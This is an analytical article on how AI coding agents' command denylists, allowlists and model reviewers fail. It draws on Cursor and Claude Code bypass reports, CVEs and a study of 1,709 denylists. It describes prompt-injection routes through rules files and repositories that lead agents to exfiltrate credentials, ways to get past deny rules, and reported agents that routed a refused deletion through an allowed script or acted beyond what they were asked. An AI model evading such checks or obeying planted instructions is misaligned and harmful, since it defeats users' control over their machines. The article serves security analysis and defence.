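On 21 July 2025, Backslash Security reported four ways that a compromised agent, meaning one that follows an attacker's instructions, could run a command on Cursor's denylist without a prompt. In each case, the text that Cursor checked was different from the command that ran.

Backslash also said that many developers copy Cursor rules files, which give the agent standing instructions, from strangers' repositories without inspecting them. An attacker could use a malicious instruction in such a file to make the agent install malware or send out the developer's login keys. According to Backslash, an agent able to run any command could also get around Cursor's other protections, such as its file-deletion protection. That follows for a compromised agent, but those protections could still stop an agent that had only made a mistake.

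### Was the list too short?

Cursor first defended the feature by arguing that users' denylists were incomplete, according to Backslash, the only source that records this defense. Adding the shells (the programs that interpret typed commands) to the lists would have blocked two of the four kinds of bypass, and adding one more system program would have made a third harder.

This defence is partly right, since a longer list would have caught more. But coding agents use shells all the time, so listing every shell would probably have brought back many of the prompts that auto-run was supposed to remove. To write such a list, an ordinary developer would also need to know the indirect ways one program can start another.

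Backslash replied that no list could be long enough, because the fourth kind of bypass worked whatever the user had listed (the next section examines this claim more generally). It also argued that the feature gave users false assurance, which would make them less careful and keep them from looking for other protection. Backslash compared Cursor's position to blaming someone for leaving one of 500 doors unlocked in a building advertised as secure.

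The npm case supports Backslash on the first point. The user had listed the exact program they wanted to stop, and the agent still ran it by accident. To prevent this, the user would have had to predict the odd ways a model might write the same command.

The argument about false assurance is harder to assess. The npm user did turn on automatic tool calls while relying on the list, which fits Backslash's description. Backslash also said that a failed promise of security is often worse than no promise, but it offered no evidence of how users behaved. A denylist that catches the usual form of a command still prevents some accidents, as the user with months of successful prompts found, though it would do little against an attacker who knew how the matching worked.

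Backslash sells security software for AI coding tools, and its report recommends the company's own extension as "the best way to guarantee safety". That promise is at least as strong as the one the report criticises. The company's commercial interest is a reason to discount its recommendation, but not the bypasses, which Backslash says Cursor acknowledged before dropping the denylist.

### What Cursor offered instead

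Cursor eventually told Backslash that it was "officially deprecating the denylist feature in release 1.3". Cursor's 1.3 *Changelog* lists the removal of the denylist "in favor of allowlists" as a security improvement, without further explanation. positron's bug report, *Executes commands without permission*, shows a copy of version 1.3.0 dated 23 July, two days after Backslash's post. The post already quoted Cursor's decision, so Cursor must have made it before the findings became public. In September, Backslash Security's *Cursor IDE Security Best Practices & Tips* (2025) credited the removal to Backslash's own research. The changelog doesn't mention Backslash, but the timing makes the claim plausible.

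After the update, forum user positron complained that the agent had run commands and deleted a file without permission, and that the new version seemed to have switched auto-run on. Someone suggested comparing the commands with the allowlist, since Cursor was deprecating the denylist. A later reply contained an apology and a promise of an update that should fix the problem.

A command the user forgets to list runs unchecked under a denylist but triggers a prompt under an allowlist. Allowlists have weaknesses too, including a flaw in Cursor's that version 1.3 fixed, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail*. Cursor's *Agent Security*, as it stood in May 2026, describes the allowlist as best-effort and "not a security guarantee".

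An allowlist also works poorly for someone who wants prompts only for a few dangerous commands, because they have to list nearly everything else. In the forum thread *Is Cursor Agent denylist not on settings UI now?*, a user wanted a prompt for every deletion and none for safe commands, but couldn't find the setting. Another participant said the agent could now delete project files inside the sandbox without asking, and that there was no way to reject the deletion afterwards. The sandbox wouldn't prevent this, because it lets commands change the project folder.

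Cursor now has a partial replacement for the denylist in Auto-review, the recommended default since version 3.6 (29 May 2026). Users can write "block instructions" in plain English, for example that every command for Amazon's cloud tool needs approval first. A model then checks whether a proposed action fits the description, so the outcome no longer depends on the command's exact text.

This should cope better with unusual wording, but it gives the user less certainty. Cursor says a block instruction makes the reviewer lean towards blocking, and warns that Auto-review "is not a security boundary". After a block, the agent may try another approach, or Cursor may show the user a prompt.

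Cursor sends a shell command to the reviewer only if the command is not on the allowlist and can't run in the sandbox. If Cursor always makes these checks first, a block instruction has no effect on a command that can run in the sandbox. A separate setting, File-Deletion Protection, can require approval for deletions even in a mode that would otherwise run them. It serves part of the old denylist's purpose, but Cursor rather than the user decides what it covers.

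### The limit in Claude Code

Claude Code's deny rules failed for a different reason. Claude Code's source code leaked in 2026, and the security company Adversa AI studied how the harness checked commands. On 2 April, the company published *Critical Claude Code vulnerability*, which concerns long compound commands (single lines containing many commands).

Adversa found that if such a line had more than a fixed number of parts, the harness didn't check them against the deny rules and showed an ordinary permission prompt instead.

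To demonstrate this, Adversa wrote a deny rule for a program that can send data over the internet. When the agent proposed running the program alone, Claude Code refused, and the agent explained that the rule applied whatever other commands were on the line. Adversa then added enough harmless commands to the line to exceed the limit. This time Claude Code displayed a prompt to approve the line, with a note that it had too many parts to check individually. If the user approved, the program ran.

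When a user was present, Claude Code showed a prompt saying that the harness hadn't checked each part of the command, so Adversa's headline that it "silently bypassed" the rules is too strong for that case. But the prompt didn't mention that the user's own rule forbade one of the parts, and a user who had written the rule months earlier might have assumed it still applied.

Adversa's main worry was a malicious repository. An attacker could publish a project whose instruction file hides a command to send out the developer's credentials among a long series of believable build steps. The developer would download the project and ask Claude Code to build it, and the agent might combine the steps into one long line. The published test shows only the skipped deny rule, so the rest of the attack is hypothetical. It would also require a user or an automated system to approve the line. The flaw didn't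 affect developers who had no deny rules.

### Why the harness stopped checking

Adversa reports that, according to an internal Anthropic ticket, complex compound commands froze the interface because the harness analysed every part separately. Anthropic's engineers fixed this by limiting the number of parts it would analyse. They argued in a code comment that legitimate commands don't contain that many parts, and that asking the user was a safe response to anything longer.

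Asking the user makes sense when no rule covers a command and the harness can't tell whether it's safe. But a deny rule means the user has already said no. If the harness skips the rule and asks anyway, the user has to decide again while looking at an unusually long command.

The comment's reasoning also depended on commands looking like those a person might write. Adversa points out that an attacker who can influence the agent can make it produce a much longer command.

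Adversa's own findings give only weak support to its claim that the flaw is evidence of an economic conflict, in which security checks and useful work compete for the same tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. The ticket, as Adversa describes it, concerns a frozen interface, and ordinary software can match a deny rule without a language model. Adversa even recommends checking every part against the deny rules before applying the limit, because matching text takes little computation. The fuller analysis of each part took more, and Anthropic's shortcut skipped the deny-rule check along with it.

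In the leaked code, Adversa also found a newer command parser that checked the deny rules before falling back to a prompt. The public version of Claude Code didn't use it. This suggests Anthropic's engineers already knew how to avoid the problem, though the code doesn't show why they hadn't yet switched.

### When nobody is there to answer

If a developer is at the keyboard, falling back from "refuse" to "ask" still gives them a chance to stop the command. But they may approve it anyway. Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted commands, and an overlong command would probably be even harder to judge.

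In an unattended run, nobody can answer a prompt, so the result depends on how the system handles it. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode is designed to block any action that would need a prompt, so the fallback should still stop the command. Other automated setups approve prompts so that the job can continue, which means a command the user had forbidden would run. Adversa says this happened when Claude Code ran non-interactively in automated build pipelines, and IT Brief New Zealand reported that many production systems already relied on automatic approval.

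### Anthropic's fix

Adversa proposed three fixes. Anthropic could refuse every command above the limit, which would be simple but would also block harmless long commands. It could add the newer parser's early check to the public version. Or it could match every part of a command against the deny rules first and apply the limit only to the slower analysis. Adversa preferred the last option because it would enforce the rules without bringing back the freezing.

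On 4 April, Adversa added a note that Anthropic had "seemingly fixed" the flaw with version 2.1.90. It pointed to a phrase in the release notes about deny rules degrading when the harness fails to parse a command.

Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) doesn't establish that version 2.1.90 fixed the flaw Adversa reported in the checks for Bash. The phrase does appear under that version, but the entry describes improvements to the tool for PowerShell, Microsoft's shell. Anthropic also dates the release 1 April, a day before Adversa published. It may have repaired both tools and mentioned only one.

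Anthropic certainly repaired related faults during the next few weeks. The changelog entries below concern deny rules or prompts that compound commands could avoid.

| Version | Date in 2026 | What Anthropic fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.98 | 9 April | Bash deny rules produced a prompt instead of a refusal for some compound commands |
| 2.1.98 | 9 April | Some compound commands avoided forced prompts in auto mode and `bypassPermissions` |
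| 2.1.101 | 10 April | A hook, a script that users can attach to tool calls, could turn a refusal into a prompt |
| 2.1.113 | 17 April | Bash deny rules missed commands that another program launched |

Two of these faults also caused a prompt instead of a refusal, but neither involved the limit that Adversa found. Several parts of the harness could each affect the decision, so the problem was broader than one performance shortcut.

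In July, Classmethod (2026) reported that version 2.1.214 made more Bash permission checks fail closed, which generally means that a check denies permission if it breaks down. On 6 November, Anthropic (2026) added a setting that denies any tool call that would otherwise wait for a prompt and lets the agent continue its turn. Since the same release, Claude Code has also refused commands covered by both a broad deny rule and an exact ask rule set for the session. Previously, it asked the user.

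Deny rules for files had also failed earlier. Claude Code could open a forbidden file through a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) until Anthropic fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-59829, in version 1.0.120 in 2025. OSV's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025) rates its severity as low.

### Removing the list or repairing it

Cursor removed its denylist, while Anthropic kept its deny rules and repaired the checks, partly because the flaws were different. Backslash had shown that Cursor's matching could miss a listed command even when it worked as designed, so fixing individual cases would have left others. In Adversa's test, the deny rule would have matched if Claude Code had applied it, which made a repair more practical.

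The two lists also served different purposes. Once Cursor moved its users to allowlists, any unlisted command would trigger a prompt, so a denylist that also triggered prompts would have added little. In Claude Code, a deny rule can make an exception to a broad allow rule, for example by blocking git push when all git commands are otherwise allowed. It can also block a command in a session with almost no prompts. Deny rules were imperfect, but removing them would have left Claude Code users with less protection.

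Because Claude Code kept its deny rules, users have to trust a check that Anthropic has needed to correct repeatedly. Someone who ran version 2.1.97 in April had weaker deny rules than someone who updated a day later, and could not have known this from the wording of their rules. The rules still depend largely on the text of a command, as Cursor's list did. Version 2.1.113 extended them to commands launched by several other programs, but Anthropic had to identify those programs first.

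## Can a list of forbidden commands be complete?

A developer usually writes a deny rule to prevent an effect, such as a deleted file or a leaked password, but the rule matches only the text of a command. Whether Anthropic could ever finish extending its deny rules therefore depends on how many ways there are to cause the same effect.

### One effect, many commands

A developer who wants to stop the agent from displaying a file of passwords might write a deny rule for `cat`, which prints a file's contents. The rule doesn't apply to `head`, which prints a file's first lines, or to the many other programs that can display text, so the agent can still display the file even if the harness enforces the rule perfectly. Chen and Lin point out that this requires no software flaw, because the other programs are working as intended.

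The shell makes the problem harder because it is a programming language, with variables, loops and conditions, and can start programs written in other languages. It also rewrites parts of a line before running it, for example by replacing a variable's name with its value. Adversa AI's *GuardFall* argued in June 2026 that a filter comparing raw text with a list can't predict the result of this rewriting. According to The Hacker News' *GuardFall Exposes Open-Source AI Coding Agents to Decades-Old Shell Injection Risks* (2026), ten of the eleven open-source agents tested were vulnerable. Some of the agents had no such filter or relied on a sandbox that users could turn off, so this result doesn't mean that ten denylists failed.

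Claude Code compensates for some variations in how a command is written. Anthropic says that before the harness compares a command with the rules, it strips a fixed set of wrapper programs, such as `timeout`, which runs another command for a limited time. A deny rule also still applies when a command starts with an environment variable (a setting for a program), whatever the variable is. An allow rule, which approves commands automatically, applies only if Claude Code recognizes the variable as safe.

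### Why the text can't settle every case

Better matching can't make a denylist complete, because a command's effect depends on more than its text. `npm test` runs whatever test script the project defines, so it might run harmless tests in one folder and delete files in another. A tool that checks only the command's text has to give the same answer in both folders, so it will be wrong in one of them. Git can also run scripts stored with a project, so Claude Code prompts when a command line changes to a different folder and then runs git there, even if each part would normally run without a prompt.

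A harness could read the script as well, but it would then have to work out what a program does without running it, and no method can do this for every program. If a checker could always determine whether a script would delete a certain file, we could use it to determine whether any given calculation finishes. For a calculation that leaves the file alone, we would check a script that performs the calculation and then deletes the file. The script deletes the file only if the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a calculation finishes, so the checker can't exist.

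Turing's proof concerns an idealized computer with unlimited memory. It doesn't rule out a checker that judges most ordinary scripts correctly, or one that refuses any script it can't analyze. The second kind could prevent every dangerous action, but it would also block some harmless ones.

A denylist can be complete in the extreme case where it forbids the shell tool entirely. If a Claude Code deny rule names the shell tool without a pattern, the harness removes the tool, and the model can't use it to run any command, including the project's tests. A developer who wants the agent to have a shell but never cause a particular effect would have to block every way to cause it.

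### What counts as a gap

Chen and Lin's June 2026 study measured how often real denylists leave such routes open. They had noticed that even a denylist built into Claude Code and maintained by its developers missed some commands.

In their terminology, an operation is an effect on the computer, such as reading a file named `.env`, where developers often store passwords. Let *L* be a denylist, *o* an operation, *c* a command available on the computer, and *a* its arguments (the options and file names that follow it). The definitions are then:

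- *L* **blocks** *o* if it matches at least one combination of *c* and *a* that performs *o*.
- *L* **fully blocks** *o* if it blocks *o* and matches every combination of *c* and *a* that performs *o*.
- *L* **incompletely blocks** *o* if it blocks *o* but fails to match at least one combination that performs *o*.

A list therefore "blocks" an operation if it covers at least one command that performs it. In the earlier example, the developer's list blocks reading the password file because it covers `cat`, but the block is incomplete because the list doesn't cover `head`. If a list has no rule against reading a file, it isn't incomplete for that operation, on the assumption that the developer didn't want to prevent it.

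The paper's printed formula for "fully blocks" contains an error. It requires

for all *c* and *a*: (*c* with *a* performs *o*) ⇒ **not** (*L* matches *c* with *a*)

This means no command performing the operation is on the list. But the definition also requires the list to block the operation, so at least one such command must be on it. These conditions can't both hold, so under this definition no list could fully block anything. Removing the "not" fixes the formula and makes it agree with Chen and Lin's explanation in words. Their results include lists that fully block an operation, so the mistake appears to be only in the notation.

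### How Chen and Lin tested 1,709 lists

Chen and Lin collected denylists from project settings on GitHub. They found 24,453 repositories with lists for Claude Code and took a random sample of 1,000. They added 136 lists for Codex and 573 for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The 1,709 lists contained 13,332 rules, or about eight each.

The study covered seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. It treated moving a file as a copy followed by a deletion.

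Chen and Lin gave each command's documentation to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which proposed operations the command might perform and the arguments it would need. The command had to perform each operation without being chained to another command.

The researchers then ran each proposal in a sandbox to see whether it worked, so the model's mistaken guesses didn't count as gaps. To test reading, they put a unique marker in a file and looked for it in the command's output. To test deletion, they checked whether the file had disappeared. If a proposal failed, the model received the error and could try again, up to five times.

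Chen and Lin applied the same procedure to the commands named in the denylists and to the other commands installed on the test computer. A list was incomplete if it blocked one command but not another that performed the same operation. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees.

### How many commands were missing

Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that tried to block it missed at least one command. These gaps were common across all three agents and in both popular and obscure projects. The most popular projects had the lowest failure rate for four of the seven operations, but that group contained only 11 lists.

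These percentages don't show how large the gaps were, because a list missing one command counts the same as a list missing 200. Chen and Lin therefore also counted the commands missing from each list. The minimum is never zero, which suggests that the counts leave out lists that were already complete.

| Operation | Fewest commands to add | Average | Most |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
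| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Change ownership | 7 | 11 | 12 |

Even the list that came closest to blocking every command for reading needed 200 more. Few people would write that many rules, and installing new software could make the list incomplete again. Changing permissions is much easier to cover, since the average list needed only three more commands. A fairly complete denylist may be realistic for a narrow operation like this, at least on one known computer.

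### Why authors miss commands

Chen and Lin tested three explanations for the gaps. They concluded that people who write denylists overlook little-known commands and leave out commands with several uses. They rejected the idea that these people miss commands whose relevant ability is hidden behind another purpose. The evidence for all three conclusions is weaker than Chen and Lin suggest.

To test whether denylist writers overlook little-known commands, the researchers compared the gaps in the lists with popularity rankings from Debian, a version of Linux. Less popular commands were more likely to be missing. It's unclear whether deletion commands follow this pattern, because the paper excludes them in one sentence and includes them in another. Denylist writers may not know the missing commands, or they may know them but think an agent is unlikely to use them.

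The second explanation is that list authors leave out versatile commands on purpose, because blocking them would also prevent harmless work. The median command that could perform several operations got past 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. This is a small effect on the scale that Chen and Lin use. It could also arise without any deliberate choice, because the study added up each command's gaps across all seven operations. A command that can both read and delete files therefore has two chances to get past a list.

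To test the third explanation, that authors missed hidden abilities, Chen and Lin looked at short community-written guides that show a command's most common uses. They expected more gaps among commands whose guides didn't mention the operation, but only 5.7% of those commands exposed a gap, compared with 40.1% of the commands whose guides did mention it.

But many commands in the second group probably can't perform the operation, so they could never expose a gap. A fairer test would compare only commands that can perform it. The percentages also don't support the paper's claim that most of the missed commands had obvious abilities. If 100 commands had an obvious ability and 900 didn't, then at those rates about 40 of the first group and 51 of the second would expose gaps. Hidden abilities may still explain many of the omissions.

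### What the study leaves out

Chen and Lin used one Debian image with a standard set of programs. Another operating system would give different counts. The true gaps could also be larger, because a developer's computer with more software might offer more ways to perform each operation, and the language model may have missed some commands.

The study didn't test network operations such as sending out passwords. Chen and Lin also had to infer the rule writers' intentions from the rules themselves, and they acknowledge that learning the writers' real intentions would require interviews.

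This inference could make a list look worse than it is. The Cursor user who blocked npm only wanted to stop the agent from starting a server. But npm can also create files, and the study translates rules against running programs into file operations. The user's list could therefore count as a failed attempt to prevent file creation.

A command missing from the list may still need approval. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user would still see a prompt for many such commands. Chen and Lin say that an incomplete list "provides no effective protection", because an attacker can use one of the missing commands. That is reasonable for an attacker when nothing else checks the command, but it doesn't follow for an agent that makes an ordinary mistake.

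### Can an incomplete list still prevent accidents?

An attacker can look for a command that isn't on the list. An agent trying to help has no reason to, and will usually choose a common command, which is the kind Anthropic's deny rules are meant to catch.

For accidents, the number of missing commands matters less than how often the agent would use them. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent made 100 accidental attempts to delete files, and 95 used the same common command. A denylist that blocked only that command would stop 95 of the attempts, even if it missed the 54 other commands in Chen and Lin's average. An attacker who knew the list could choose one of those 54 every time, so the same list could be nearly useless against an attack.

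Accidents are also common enough to justify some protection. In the public reports Zhong and colleagues collected, unrequested actions by the model far outnumbered prompt injections.

A very short list can be useful when the possible damage is severe. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* described the few deletion prompts that remain in `bypassPermissions` mode as "a circuit breaker against model error". These prompts barely inconvenience users, who rarely want an agent to wipe their home directory or the whole file system. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the code editor VS Code also requires approval by default for risky commands such as `rm` and `del`, which delete files.

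Even so, checking a command's text can't catch every accident. Zhong and colleagues believe the command behind the Antigravity deletion named the right folder. If so, a rule against deleting a whole drive wouldn't have prevented the deletion.

An agent may also treat a refusal as a technical problem and try something else. One Cursor user's agent moved a refused deletion into a script the user had already allowed. Some of the 95 blocked attempts in the invented example could succeed on a second try in the same way. Chen and Lin tested commands rather than agents, so their results don't show how often this happens.

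The other risk is false assurance, which Backslash criticised in Cursor's list. In *The Receipt Was Lying*, Rowan (2026) imagines a developer who sets up deny rules, goes to bed and loses a production system because of a flaw in how Claude Code checked compound commands. Rowan says a vulnerability report about this flaw was closed as "Informative", a label bug-reporting programs generally use for reports they don't think require a fix. The label would make sense if Anthropic saw deny rules only as protection against accidents, although it fixed several related flaws in April.

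Vendors now tend to state the limits. Microsoft calls its approval rules for terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Google's *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)*, which covers its Gemini CLI agent, marks the old setting for blocking commands as deprecated and directs users to a newer policy engine. But the new engine can also match commands by their opening words or by a pattern, so a rule moved there can still miss a different command that has the same effect.

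### Blocking the effect

A sandbox can protect a file without a list of every program that might read it. The operating system checks access to the file itself, so it blocks obscure commands as well as familiar ones.

According to Anthropic's May 2026 description, a Claude Code deny rule against reading a file covers the built-in file tools and the shell commands that the harness recognizes as reading files, but not a script that opens the file directly. If the user turns on the sandbox, Claude Code adds the rule to the sandbox's restrictions, and the operating system can then stop the script too.

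Sandboxing also has gaps. According to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, the VS Code sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but the agent's built-in file tools rely on separate permission checks. By default, the sandbox also doesn't block outbound network access.

A sandbox helps least with files that the agent is supposed to change. If the agent can write to the project folder, the operating system can't distinguish deleting an old test at the user's request from deleting a day's work by mistake. A rule against the usual delete command could still prevent that mistake, though it would miss dozens of other ways to delete files.

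## Do lists of permitted commands hold up better?

An allowlist handles unforeseen commands better than a denylist, because the harness requires approval for any command the user hasn't listed. But this advantage disappears if the harness misreads a command or a rule permits too much, and both problems have occurred repeatedly.

### One unfamiliar command, two lists

Suppose one developer uses a denylist that lets an agent run everything except `rm`, `rmdir` and `git push`. Another uses an allowlist that lets it run only `ls`, `git status` and `npm test` without asking. The agent proposes `truncate`, a program that can empty a file. Neither developer has heard of it, so it is on neither list. The first developer's agent runs the command and may erase the file's contents, while the second developer sees a prompt first.

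The allowlist contains no more information about `truncate` than the denylist. If the agent had proposed `tree`, which only prints a folder's layout, the denylist would again have let it run and the allowlist would again have produced a prompt. Forgetting to list a command can lose the first developer a file, but it only interrupts the second.

Allowlists are also easier to maintain. Chen and Lin found that denylists meant to prevent deletion missed 54 commands on average. A developer with an allowlist doesn't need to know about those commands, because any command not on the list triggers a prompt.

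Imprecise matching also does less harm in a list of permitted commands than in a denylist. Anthropic warns that rules about a command's arguments are fragile, citing a rule meant to let `curl`, a download tool, reach only GitHub. The rule doesn't match if the address begins with `https` instead of `http`. In an allow rule, that mistake causes an unnecessary prompt, while in a deny rule it lets through a request the user meant to block.

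| What goes wrong | Result under a denylist | Result under an allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| The user never thought of a dangerous command | It runs | A prompt |
| The user never thought of a harmless command | It runs | An unnecessary prompt |
| The harness doesn't recognize a listed command | A forbidden command runs | An unnecessary prompt |
| The harness overlooks a second command on the line | A forbidden command may run | An unlisted command may run |
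| A rule covers more than the user intended | Harmless commands trigger a prompt or a refusal | Dangerous commands may run |

When an unlisted command triggers a prompt, though, an allowlist helps only if the user refuses the dangerous commands. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their prompts. At that rate, if an agent proposed 100 dangerous commands that were on neither list, the denylist would stop none and the allowlist about 14. In a mode that blocks unlisted commands instead of asking, such as Claude Code's `dontAsk`, the allowlist would stop all 100. The allowlist's advantage is therefore largest in unattended runs, where nobody can approve a dangerous command by mistake.

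### When the harness misreads the command

An allowlist depends on the harness identifying every command on the line. Cursor's allowlist has had three published flaws, each listed in the CVE system, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

The first, CVE-2025-54131, affected Cursor versions before 1.3 and let a command nested inside a permitted one run without approval. MITRE's *Cursor bypasses its allow list to execute arbitrary commands* (2025) gives it a severity of 6.4 out of 10, or medium. The second was a parsing error with a similar result in versions from 1.3.4 up to but not including 2.0. The security company HiddenLayer describes it in *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), and it scores 9.8, or critical, in *CVE-2025-62354* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The third affected versions before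 2.3 and let some commands built into the shell run without being on the list and change settings that influence trusted commands. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* shows a score of 7.2, or high.

These scores are a poor guide to which flaw was worst. The first two flaws were rated the same for possible damage, but the scorers made opposite assumptions about how hard an attack would be, what access it would need and whether the user would have to take part. The third flaw scores 7.2 on version 4.0 of the scoring system but 9.8 on version 3.1, the score given in *CVE-2026-22708* by CERT.hr, Croatia's national cybersecurity team.

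All three flaws affected users who had chosen to let listed commands run automatically. An attacker would usually also have needed a way to influence the agent, such as prompt injection. MITRE's record for the first flaw listed no exploitation as of August 2025. But developers often nest one command inside another for ordinary reasons, so an agent could also have run an unlisted command this way by accident.

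In its changelog for version 1.3, Cursor presented the move from denylists to allowlists as a security improvement. HiddenLayer reported its allowlist bypass on 29 July 2025, the same month that Backslash published its findings about the denylist, and didn't get confirmation of a fix until 5 November. By October, Cursor stated in its documentation that it did not consider the allowlist a security control. In its reply to HiddenLayer, it called the list "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommended the sandbox. Cursor's positions are compatible, since an allowlist can be safer than a denylist and still be too weak to stop an attacker.

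Carelessness at Cursor may not fully explain its three flaws published within six months, because other products have had similar trouble. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that one of eight anonymized coding agents checked its allowlist incorrectly and that several agents misread lines containing more than one command. *ParseGap* (2026) reports 15 enforcement defects across eight agents, seven of which arose because the agent and the shell read a command differently.

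A better explanation for the first two Cursor flaws is that the shell has many ways to put one command inside another. After Cursor fixed one form of nesting, HiddenLayer got a similar result with different syntax. Denylists have this problem too, but an allowlist has a natural fallback, since the harness can approve only lines it can fully interpret and ask about the rest. Claude Code asks when it can't parse a line. This approach fails when the parser misreads a line without registering an error.

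The third flaw is harder to explain as a parsing problem, because some commands could run without being on the list. Changing a program's environment can also change what a permitted command does, even when its text matches the rule exactly.

### When one rule permits almost anything

A broad rule can make an allowlist ineffective even if the harness reads every command correctly. The clearest examples are rules that allow interpreters, the programs that run code in languages such as Python and JavaScript. `Bash(python:*)`, which can also be written `Bash(python *)`, lets the agent run Python with any arguments. A Python program can delete files, read passwords, contact a server or start commands that aren't on the list.

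These rules are common. Anthropic reported that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for the shell. It said that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have interpreter rules, which it considers "essentially equivalent in practice".

Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, 48% of active users have a rule that permits nearly anything, and almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one of these. In the second, about 24% of active users have such a rule. Even then, the allowlist does little to restrict roughly a quarter of active users, at least where those rules apply.

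Anthropic added that "that share" was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks, but didn't specify whether it meant the share of people with any allow rule or only those with broad ones. Neither share could keep growing that fast for long. The figures also come from the announcement that made auto mode the default, and evidence that people had already weakened their own permission checks supported Anthropic's case for the change.

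"Essentially equivalent" is fair if an attacker controls the agent, because the attacker can write the whole attack in Python. It's less accurate for accidents. A user who has allowed only Python still gets a prompt if the agent mistakenly proposes `rm`, whereas a user who allows every command doesn't. This protection weakens when the agent works through short Python scripts, because its mistakes will then be in scripts that run without a prompt.

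*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026), an independent count, found far fewer broad rules. Of 2,660 public GitHub repositories set up for coding agents, 67 (2.5%) had settings that allowed any shell command or gave broad access to a program able to run other code. Those 67 were 12.6% of the 533 repositories with settings files or hooks, though not all 533 had an allowlist.

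The two results could both be correct, because Anthropic counted users, while Kapner and colleagues, most of them at the software company Red Hat, counted published files. Claude Code keeps approvals from its prompts in a local settings file, which developers have less reason to publish than the project's shared settings. The study's sample also favored repositories that advertise their agent tools. Neither source shows how often an agent used a broad rule to do something the user would have refused.

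Some broad approvals come from skills, which are packages of instructions that a user installs for an agent. Another 101 repositories, or 3.8%, contained skills that requested advance approval for broad use of tools. In Claude Code, this approval ends when the user sends the next message, so it lasts for much less time than a saved rule.

### What one "don't ask again" can authorize

A developer can also authorize more than they realize with a single answer. Choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" in the prompt for `npm test` saves a rule for `npm test *`, though the developer was probably thinking about only one test run.

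Suppose they give this answer on Monday. On Thursday the agent writes a new test that starts by clearing out a folder, but it specifies the wrong folder. It then runs `npm test`. No prompt appears because the command is the same as Monday's, even though it now runs different code. In Manual mode, the developer could have caught the mistake when the agent asked to edit the test file. In `acceptEdits` mode, neither the edit nor the run would normally trigger a prompt.

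The saved rule also doesn't expire, so it would cover any tests that a colleague or an outside contributor might add next month.

According to *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026), a persistent approval in Codex creates a rule for commands that begin with the same words, and the rule stays in force in other projects. An approval that made sense for a developer's own code could therefore apply to a repository they had just downloaded from a stranger.

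### What a narrow rule looks like

Suppose the agent often needs to run a Python script that checks a website for broken links. Each rule below would let Claude Code run the script without a permission prompt.

| Rule | What runs without a prompt |
|---|---|
| `Bash(python scripts/check_links.py)` | This script, with no options |
| `Bash(python scripts/check_links.py *)` | This script, with any options |
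| `Bash(python scripts/*)` | Anything that begins this way, including a script the agent has just written in that folder |
| `Bash(python *)` | Any Python program |
| `Bash` | Any shell command |

The first rule is enough if the script never takes options, and the second is reasonable if the options are harmless. The agent might still change the script, so the developer could add an ask rule for edits to that file. The agent could then run the script without a prompt but would need approval to change it with its editing tools.

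A rule can permit more than it appears to. `devbox run` starts a command inside a prepared development environment, so `Bash(devbox run *)` permits any command placed after `devbox run`, including deletions. Anthropic recommends writing a separate rule for each inner command, such as `Bash(devbox run npm test)`.

A rule can also permit less than its text suggests, because the product that enforces it may add its own limits. `find` searches for files but can also run another program on the results, so Kapner and colleagues first counted `find` rules with an asterisk as permission to run anything. They then learned from Anthropic's documentation that Claude Code doesn't let such a rule approve `find` commands that run programs or delete files, and they removed 62 findings.

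The product can also suggest a narrow rule so the user doesn't have to write one. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a dictionary of about 130 entries in OpenCode that records how many words identify each kind of command. The entry for `git` is two words, so choosing "always allow" for a commit saves the rule `git commit *`, which doesn't cover `git push`. The entry for `npm run` is three, which limits the approval to one named script. But OpenCode allows most actions inside the project by default, so many users may never see the prompt that would create such a rule.

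*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends showing what an approval covers before saving it. It also recommends storing saved approvals in a file the model can't write to in any mode, so that the model can't grant itself more permissions. Claude Code follows the first recommendation but doesn't fully follow the second, because `bypassPermissions` mode lets the agent write to the `.claude` folder, where Claude Code stores saved approvals.

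Even a well-chosen rule permits an action whether or not the user wants it at that moment. A rule allowing `git commit *`, for example, permits a commit the user requested but also one the agent makes halfway through a repair. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within the workspace they were allowed to use but did more than they were asked.

Narrow rules also bring back prompts, because an exact rule stops matching when the agent adds even one option to the command. A developer who is tired of answering prompts can replace ten exact rules with `Bash(python *)`, but then an unfamiliar Python program runs as freely as it would under a denylist. Claude Code's auto mode ignores such broad rules so that a model can review the commands they would have allowed.

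## How does a model approve commands in the user's place?

A model reviewer can compare an action with what the user asked for, which an allow rule cannot do. Anthropic introduced one in March 2026 with Claude Code's auto mode and published its design and error rates. OpenAI later added a reviewer to Codex, and Amazon later added one to Kiro, with some design differences.

### Which actions go to the reviewer

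Anthropic divides tool calls into three tiers, and only the third reaches the reviewer.

The first tier covers tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and any action that matches one of the user's rules. Deny rules still block actions, ask rules still bring up a prompt, and narrow allow rules, such as one for `npm test`, still let a command run at once. But when a session enters auto mode, the harness suspends allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as `Bash(python *)`, until the user leaves the mode.

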